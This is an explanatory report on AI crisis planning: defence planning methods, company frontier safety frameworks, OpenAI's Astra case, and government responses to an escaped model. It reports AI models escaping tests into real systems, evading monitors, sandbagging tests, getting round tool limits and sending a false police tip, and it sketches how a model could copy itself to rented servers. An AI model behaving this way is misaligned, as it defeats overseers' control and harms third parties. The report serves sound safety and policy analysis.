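The method's record is encouraging but hard to measure, because nobody can count the surprises it prevented. In 1987 it exposed an unstated assumption in proposed American doctrine that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and its drafters then addressed the point directly. In late 2000 it showed a manufacturer that its plans relied on a continuing boom. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much to prepare. Dewar calls the method a "post-planning" tool. It can improve a plan, but an organisation needs some other way to choose what to plan for.

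### Planning for capabilities

Defence analysts began working on how to weigh likely cases against dangerous ones in the 1990s. American planners used to set requirements with a point scenario, a single detailed story with one warning time, one enemy strength and one set of allies. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a RAND study for the Pentagon, proposed replacing it with capabilities-based planning, which he defined as planning, under uncertainty, to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) adds that the older analysis went wrong more by using single scenarios than by using threats. British pandemic planners made the same mistake with influenza. The Pentagon still relies on single scenarios, since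 CSIS reports that classified guidance in March 2025 named a Chinese seizure of Taiwan as its "sole pacing scenario".

Davis's method has five steps:

1. List plausible scenarios to widen the range of thinking. His own list has 15, from a North Korean invasion to attacks on drug lords.
2. Work out which difficult missions recur across them. He found seven, including stopping an invading army quickly. Leaders should ignore anything the services will do anyway, and he thinks it would be silly for a defence secretary to spend time urging the air force to control the air.
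3. Break each mission into the components that all have to work. Stopping an invasion takes deployed forces, working command and intelligence, a way past enemy air defences, and weapons that destroy vehicles.
4. Test possible forces across many circumstances, and record where each one succeeds, struggles or fails.
5. Choose among them within a budget, using judgment as well as analysis.

The fourth step shows why a single scenario misleads. Davis's target was to stop an invading army within 100 km using aircraft and missiles. A simplified version of his calculation is:

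distance = enemy speed × (days lost to air defences + vehicles to destroy ÷ (aircraft × kills per aircraft per day))

In a favourable case, the enemy advances 35 km a day, its air defences hold out for one day, and it stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defenders have 100 aircraft, each destroying four vehicles a day. The enemy then advances about 120 km. (Davis also counts reinforcements, which bring the distance close to 100.)

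| Change to the favourable case | Distance before the enemy stops |
|---|---|
| None | 120 km |
| Twice as many aircraft | 80 km |
| Enemy moves twice as fast | 245 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 260 km |
| Five days of air defences, and twice as many aircraft | 220 km |
| Enemy stops only after losing 3,000 vehicles | 300 km |

A planner who tested only the favourable case would buy more aircraft. But if air defences hold out for five days, doubling the aircraft saves just 40 km, and the money would be better spent on getting past the defences sooner. Similarly, an AI ministry might find that adding analysts to its emergency plan would help little if getting permission to act took five days.

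In the fifth step, Davis scores each purchase from 0 to 10 on its value in two types of war, on managing the force, and on reassuring allies and deterring enemies. The existing force scores 5. He weights the scores and compares them with cost. All his figures are illustrative.

| Purchase | Cost, $ billion | Overall score | Gain over existing force per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small precision bombs | 0.05 | 6.2 | 24 |
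| Permanent joint headquarters | 0.25 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Support for independent brigades | 0.30 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 0.60 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Larger command and surveillance package | 2.00 | 7.0 | 1 |

Davis divides the whole score by the cost. Dividing only the improvement by the cost, as in the last column, is a better guide to where the next dollar should go, and it gives the same ranking. He thinks the bombs and the headquarters would rank high even if many assumptions changed. He also warns that there is no rigorous way to trade one mission against another, so planners should not base a decision on the scores alone.

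In capabilities-based planning, planners start with missions and work out what each one requires, whereas the Robust Decision Making that Californian water planners used starts with a plan.

### Fifteen scenarios, twelve about terrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security applied capabilities-based planning to domestic emergencies after the attacks of September 2001. Officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, broke each into the tasks responders would have to perform, and grouped the most important tasks into capabilities. States and cities used the resulting Target Capabilities List of 2007, which had 37 entries, to judge what they lacked.

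Twelve of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, including a nuclear device, anthrax, nerve gas and contaminated food. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* cites this as a case where the choice of scenarios skewed the list of capabilities towards one kind of threat. If planners rank capabilities by how many scenarios call for them, one that helps only against terrorists can score up to 12, while one that helps only in natural disasters can score at most 3. Hurricane Katrina killed well over a thousand people in 2005, two years before the list came out.

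The bias did limited damage because many entries on the 2007 list, such as mass care and emergency medical treatment, are useful after any disaster. The later planning steps could not have corrected the bias, because they all took the 15 scenarios as given. Davis treats the opening list of scenarios as a way to broaden the imagination, but twelve of the 15 covered the same kind of threat, which has the opposite effect. In 2011 the federal government replaced the 2007 list with a broader set of core capabilities.

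### Does uncertainty excuse anyone from choosing?

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made the best-known case for expecting predictions to fail in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). He accepted that defence planners have to predict and should try to improve, but because their long-range record was poor, he thought they should design programmes on the assumption that they would often be wrong. He recommended shortening the time between an idea and its use, making production lines easier to switch, favouring adaptable equipment, buying more for the short term, and encouraging competing designs. The Iraq war supports his argument, since American troops invaded in 2003 with many vehicles that gave little protection against roadside bombs, and the Pentagon began buying mine-resistant ones in large numbers only in 2007.

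Michael Fitzsimmons criticised the opposite failing in *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006), after the Pentagon's reviews of 2001 and 2006 had made uncertainty a central theme. Every defence budget relies on a prediction, stated or not, because the money has to be spent on something. If planners say that the future is unknowable, they weaken the analysis that could have challenged that prediction. Leaders then fall back on their own beliefs, or use uncertainty as an excuse to leave last year's budget unchanged.

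The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Danzig's recommendations require giving something up, since an adaptable vehicle is usually worse at any one job than a specialised one, and developing competing designs costs more than developing one. Fitzsimmons's criticism applies to planners who describe a wide range of futures and then cut nothing. It also applies to some planners who talk of priorities. An analyst at the Stimson Center, for example, argues that the 2026 strategy claims to focus on the most important threat while also promising to deal with lesser ones. One way to check a plan that stresses uncertainty is to ask what the organisation has stopped doing because of the plan. If the ministry with twelve officials adopts "flexibility" as its principle and all twelve keep their old jobs, Fitzsimmons's criticism applies to it.

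### Where the military comparison breaks down

Much of the case for funding the capacity to fight a second war is that it makes a rival less likely to start one, so the force may be worth its cost even if it never fights. Preparing for an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack may also discourage some attackers, particularly foreign states, but it can't deter an accident such as a developer's mistake. Planners who apply the reasoning behind a military budget to AI should count a deterrent benefit only if the scenario has an attacker who would notice the preparation.

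Armies can also watch their rivals. Koch could warn Patton because German divisions moved by road and rail, which took weeks. Government testers can measure what a model can do if its developer gives them access, but a criminal group that uses the model to plan an attack may show no build-up. Because AI planners can count less on a warning, they have more reason to finish the slow parts of a plan in advance.

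The largest difference between armed forces and a ministry is that armed forces spend most of peacetime training, and commanders can reassign them. The United States has about 1.3 million active troops and 760,000 in the reserves and National Guard. CSIS estimates that the much-publicised deployments to the southern border and American cities used less than 1% of them. A ministry that reassigns one of its twelve officials moves 8% of its staff, and that official was already busy. Patton could also redirect three divisions with a telephone call because he commanded them, but a ministry can't order a data-centre operator to do anything unless a law already allows it.

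## Preparing inside an AI company

Managers at an AI company can pause a training run or withdraw a product without passing a law or persuading another organisation, which a ministry usually can't do. Several large developers have published rules for when they would do so. These rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a similar policy.

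AI companies' preparedness frameworks deal almost entirely with tail scenarios. Companies handle fraud and abusive content under their ordinary usage rules, while the frameworks separately allocate staff and computing time to severe events.

### Rules that start from a capability

A company first chooses a few kinds of catastrophe to prepare for. For each one, it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could make that catastrophe much easier to cause. It then tests new models, and if one reaches a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and in some cases before developing it further.

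This method needs no forecast of when a dangerous model will arrive. A company doesn't have to decide whether AI that can design a new virus is more likely in 2027 or 2035, because the rule takes effect whenever tests find the ability. Likelihood matters earlier, when the company draws up its list of catastrophes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new (people could not already cause it without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

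A danger counts as plausible if the company can describe a chain of events that leads to it. A danger with a 5% chance and one with a 0.1% chance therefore get the same treatment once both are on the list. The list stays stable when forecasters disagree, but it doesn't help a manager divide testers between the two. Dangers must also be measurable, so one that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold, however bad it would be.

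### One threshold, from test to release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. Critical is the company's highest rating, one level above "High". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

On 6 August, after several days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the test environments and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also set monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning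 a model writes out as it works, and to interrupt risky activity. The company took these steps before it had finished measuring the danger. That was sensible, because a missed danger could have done far more harm than a few weeks' delay from a false alarm.

OpenAI's testing of its Astra model took until 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how testers began with ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because it may have seen the answers during training, the testers built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.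 It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published examples come mainly from browsers and an operating system. The company therefore had to use judgment, and it chose the more cautious reading.

The safeguards address two dangers, the first of which is criminals using the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight jailbreaks would still have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other defences include programs that screen conversations and teams that investigate suspicious accounts. OpenAI also initially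 gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The second danger is a model that attacks something without permission. OpenAI gave both models its hardest hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it also set up monitoring of all the model's use of outside tools.

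OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It did both under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But a framework that relies on tests becomes less reliable as models get better at hiding what they can do.

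Four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model rated High, and a company starting from nothing would probably have needed much longer. The decision to release rested on OpenAI's own judgment that it had "sufficiently" minimised the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's case partly answers this, because the framework did delay a commercially important model, but people outside the company still could not tell from it how much safety was required.

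### Three companies' lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company still described it as its foundation in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
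| How likelihood enters | A plausible chain of events must lead to the harm | The developer must argue that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | A threshold depends on the extra harm to expect from the model |
| Notable omissions | Manipulation, nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, manipulation, nuclear weapons | Job losses, concentration of power |
| If rivals do not follow | May relax its safeguards after checking that the risk has changed and announcing it | Keeps its own plans but does not promise to meet its recommendations for the industry alone | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |

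All three companies have reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had made this change and decided to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Anthropic's table surprisingly has no threshold for cyberattacks, the disaster that people in the industry most expect. The company addresses the danger with cyber safeguards on its released models, but the rules that force a decision at a set point don't cover it.

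Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's Critical level requires either progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months or an AI researcher better than any human. Anthropic's threshold requires either double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, with much of the increase plausibly due to automation, or models that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That would put Anthropic close to its own threshold, while the same acceleration at OpenAI would be well short of Critical.

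Companies also find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. In July it changed the definition again, so that the threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady. That may be reasonable, but an outsider would struggle to apply the rule without the company's internal figures.

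Outsiders now have less information about companies' leading AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a Stanford index of how openly companies describe these models fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that without enforcement, commercial pressure usually overrides voluntary restraint. It proposes that governments verify and enforce the companies' commitments.

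Thresholds would miss some dangers even if they all worked. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, lists ways AI could go very badly, including a small group seizing power and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. Its author guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" with no single cause. This is one person's guess, but the gap is real, because a hundred moderate harms from a hundred models would cross no threshold. The author also warns that restricting access to powerful models, a common safeguard against misuse, could concentrate power among the few who keep access.

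### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy centred on a public commitment that did not depend on what anyone else did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. For AI that could automate Anthropic's research, for example, its plans include ambitious security projects and a central log of important development work. Under the stricter industry recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that even the best-funded states could not use or steal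 the model to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported still gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company probably could not achieve the highest safeguards alone. A RAND study had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

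These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened. The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and delayed Astra for longer, and it remained a leading developer. A company that had to wait years for security it could not build would be less likely to remain one.

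Anthropic kept some conditional promises. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as long as necessary to show that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. If several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This last case looks the most like the present market.

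In return, the company accepted more scrutiny. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on those goals. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. If the company's case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

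*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely mostly on what the company chooses to disclose. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company would break. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who developed the original idea with METR in 2023, explains that one aim was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards.

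That purpose is most at risk. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. A public goal creates some pressure, but a team has less reason to hurry if it can miss the goal and explain why than if missing it would block a launch. The early evidence is modestly encouraging. By April the company had launched the security projects on its roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones, although starting a project is an easy goal to meet.

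### The legal minimum

The law sets a minimum that companies can't lower by rewriting their voluntary policies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

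The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, which the companies' own thresholds do not require. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and carries fines.

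In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own list a year earlier, but covered it again in this compliance document because of the European rules. It is less clear whether this changes how many people work on manipulation.

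Under both sets of rules, the reporting periods begin when the developer learns of an incident, so slow detection isn't directly penalized. A company that takes three months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

### Rehearsing the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

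The insiders expect trouble much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers implied only about a one in six chance of an AI disaster by 2031. The insiders did not define "major event", so they might count an attack smaller than the panel's disaster. Even so, if many of a company's senior people expect such an event within a year, it belongs in the company's base case.

OpenAI's position is compatible with that, since an organisation can rehearse a scenario without giving it a probability, as bank regulators do. But an executive who thinks an attack is inevitable, rather than avoidable, has a reason to move money from prevention to recovery.

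The rehearsals that Curi describes include searching for worst cases, but they focus mainly on educating members of Congress so that companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. Like Exercise Cygnus in Britain, they start when it is too late to prevent the harm. A company has good reasons to plan for a hostile Congress, but that plan won't help a water utility whose pumps have stopped, as a rehearsal with the utility might.

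Smaller attacks are already happening. Curi cites a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools, including some built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell the data. Anthropic's safeguards could at most have hindered that last step, because the tools for the theft came from elsewhere.

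### Ordinary failures

On the day Curi's article appeared, Anthropic published a report on much smaller problems, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour in testing and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal.

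A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website on 18 July, and Anthropic did not find out for more than two months, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip arrived. The tip does not seem to have diverted any officers.

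More serious incidents had come to light over the summer, and the companies had been slow to notice some of those too. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this breach led Anthropic to search its own records.

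| Incident | How the company found it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, disclosed on 21 July | OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to people who spoke to Reuters |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic searched about 141,000 records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a fourth organisation's systems in January | Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR |
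| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July | Anthropic found it more than two months later |

The incidents in the first three rows all happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four of the tests in which Claude got out. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly and it was connected to the real internet. Testers normally switch off a model's cyber safeguards for such tests to measure its full ability. Work meant to guard against a catastrophic cyberattack therefore caused several real, if limited, break-ins. Such tests are still worth running, but their budget has to include the cost of isolating them properly.

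Some of the work on extremes also helps with ordinary failures. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A company can use the same kind of search to find ordinary failures, such as a false police tip. OpenAI's efforts to keep Astra within its permissions had a similar benefit. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

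Thresholds help much less, because they measure what a model could do at its most dangerous. A model far below every threshold can still make a bad decision and fill in a web form. Anthropic's policy lists the company's plan to log and analyse all critical development work under automated research, the most advanced threshold, although the plan is also a goal on the safety roadmap. The false tip suggests that companies need such records well before a model can do a research team's work.

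Safeguards against extreme scenarios can also make ordinary work harder. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including network defense. A hospital's security team could lose an afternoon to a false alarm from a safeguard meant to prevent a much larger attack. A company that can't fund everything should put detection first, since it helps with both ordinary and extreme failures and was weak for both this year.

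### How much of a company works on safety

Outsiders can read the frameworks but can't easily find out how many people or processors companies assign to them. OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20%. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company.

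The first version set aside a share of a fixed stock of computing power for one research team. If a company's computing power tripled every year, 20% of its 2023 stock would be less than 1% of its total by 2026. The second version grows with the company, but its size depends on what counts as safety work. A filter that blocks harmful requests, a monitor on a coding tool and a study of deceptive models could all qualify, though companies need the first two partly to run their products.

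Other figures are scarcer. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring Astra in use has a "significant compute cost" but gave no number. Its two-week pause took about 4% of a year from the training runs it affected. Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's dangerous abilities during tests. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with the standard of matching the effort likely attackers would make. The new standard makes more sense in principle, since attackers' efforts vary, but it is harder to check. The current policy makes one official responsible for ensuring that safety work has enough resources, but sets no minimum. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic published its latest risk report on time, but not whether the testers had enough computing power to do their work properly.

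## Preparing a government for an AI emergency

The safeguards an AI company controls work only inside its own network. If a model gets past them, governments have to deal with it, and most of what they would need takes longer to arrange than the emergency might last. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers a quick way to find the gaps. Officials imagine that an unreleased frontier model has copied itself to rented cloud computers today. They work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and which legal powers that agency would need to stop the copies.

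### Noticing the escape

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can move in a little over two hours. One or two servers with eight high-end chips each could then run the copy, and many ordinary customers rent such servers. Suppose the model copies itself out on a Friday night and pays for the servers with stolen card details.

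The cloud company would see a new customer using its machines heavily, which would give it little reason for suspicion. The card's owner might complain to a bank on Monday. Only the developer could readily recognise the model, so the government would probably depend on the developer to notice and report the escape. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both slow this year to notice break-ins by their own models.

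Reporting laws leave gaps here. California's SB 53 counts the theft or leak of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been injured. An escape that has hurt nobody may still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute that for most of the 15 days the law allows for reporting. The EU's code of practice is clearer, listing a model copying out its own weights as a serious incident and giving the developer five days to report it. At the speed above, a model could make more than fifty copies in that time, one after another.

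Wasil and colleagues described a related problem in their 2024 study of the US federal government. In their loss-of-control scenario, tests suggest that a new model may soon be able to break out of a company's secure research systems and copy itself to a remote data centre. A few employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. The study recommends regular government interviews with company staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, and auditors stationed inside companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The hotline is probably the cheapest of these, but it would have done little about this year's break-ins because the companies' staff had not noticed them. An inspector with access to the logs might have noticed the break-ins.

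### Putting somebody in charge

A 2016 presidential directive divides the response to a major cyberattack among three American agencies. The FBI pursues the attackers, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. This arrangement is poorly suited to an escaped AI model because there may be no attacker to arrest, the company that lost the model is both a victim and the source of the danger, and the government's main civilian model testers work outside these three agencies, in the Department of Commerce.

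*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and checking which people at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators would take part in a response. Neither step costs much. A Chatham House study cited in the paper found that officials built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, instead of beforehand.

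In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha proposes that a public authority write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. Reviewers could compare the plans before a crisis. They might find, for example, that a developer expects the cloud company to cut off a customer while the cloud company expects to wait for a court order.

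Mengesha borrows from international health rules, which oblige countries to report possible emergencies within a fixed time, and from nuclear safety, where a standard scale lets every country describe an accident in the same terms. He also suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The bond would be hard to run, because someone would have to decide, probably in court, whether the promised conditions had been met, but the filing is worth having without it.

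Mengesha gives the example of a model that escapes but then fails to improve itself. He finds that company safety policies lack explicit triggers for this case. It deserves a plan more than most, because a government would have the best chance of containing this kind of escape.

### Switching off the copies

Most cloud companies would probably stop the servers voluntarily if the developer and the police both called. The difficult cases are companies that doubt the story, fear lawsuits from innocent customers, or are in another country.

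American courts already allow something similar. In 2021, a court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned mail servers. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI used another court order to remove Chinese state hackers' software from hundreds of small-office and home routers. In both cases, the FBI removed a known program from many machines whose owners were mostly unaware of it. But the software stayed where it was while agents prepared, and an escaped model might move to other machines.

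In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting communications, energy or the supply of money. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. To use this power against a model that had only rented some servers so far, ministers would have to conclude that it threatened damage on that scale. The government chose not to use the power even for Covid-19. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a narrower and more suitable power, which would let the technology secretary direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, to take specific steps when national security is at risk.

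British powers would do little about a server in Virginia or Singapore. More than 70 countries, though not China or Russia, have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each to keep a contact point open day and night. Those contact points exist mainly to preserve evidence and trace suspects.

Many of the things a government would need to respond to an escaped AI model would also be useful in lesser emergencies, so the scenario helps to separate no-regret measures from tail insurance.

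| Measure | Where else it helps | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead agency, with a deputy | Almost every emergency | No-regret |
| Hotline staffed by people who understand AI | Stolen weights, misuse of released models | No-regret |
| Power to make a cloud company suspend one customer | Ransomware gangs, fraud | No-regret, if courts can review it quickly |
| Method for recognising copies of a model | Stolen weights | In between |
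| Plan for shutting down whole data centres in several countries | Almost nowhere | Tail insurance |

The ministry with twelve officials could arrange the first row in a week. The last would take years of negotiation.

### The capability pilot of 2026

Mengesha and four colleagues tried to do this sorting systematically in August 2026. They applied capability planning, a method defence planners developed to avoid preparing for a single predicted war, to four classes of threat. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, and looked for published scenarios to fit the eight possible combinations of answers.

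| Threat class | The three axes | Gap between need and what a government could improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few actors hold the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI repeatedly improved itself? | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? | 57% |
| Biological attack or accident | Intended? Authorised? Few actors? | 38% |
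| Cyberattack or accident | Intended? Few actors? No human approval? | 36% |

Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 (one of the paper's charts counts 29). The team chose scenarios to differ from one another as much as possible, rather than choosing the most likely ones. When several fit the same combination, it generally took the more severe.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". They had time to rate 13. For each scenario, a rater judged whether the capability met a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Raters also scored its effect on the crisis and its harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

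A rater moved through the scenario step by step and made each rating at the first moment when the need existed, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. With the escaped model, the need to cut off the servers arises on Friday night, but the government doesn't know until the developer calls, and it can't reach the target until somebody finds the copies. Each day that detection is delayed therefore makes the power to cut off servers less valuable.

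Once the ratings exist, a government can apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities. The pilot compared five.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
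| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test, and the scenario threatens human existence |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under almost every rule. This is the pilot's most useful result, because officials who disagree about how cautious to be could still agree on what to do first. It also matches the early finding from Britain's Exercise Pegasus that people needed more clarity about who decides what.

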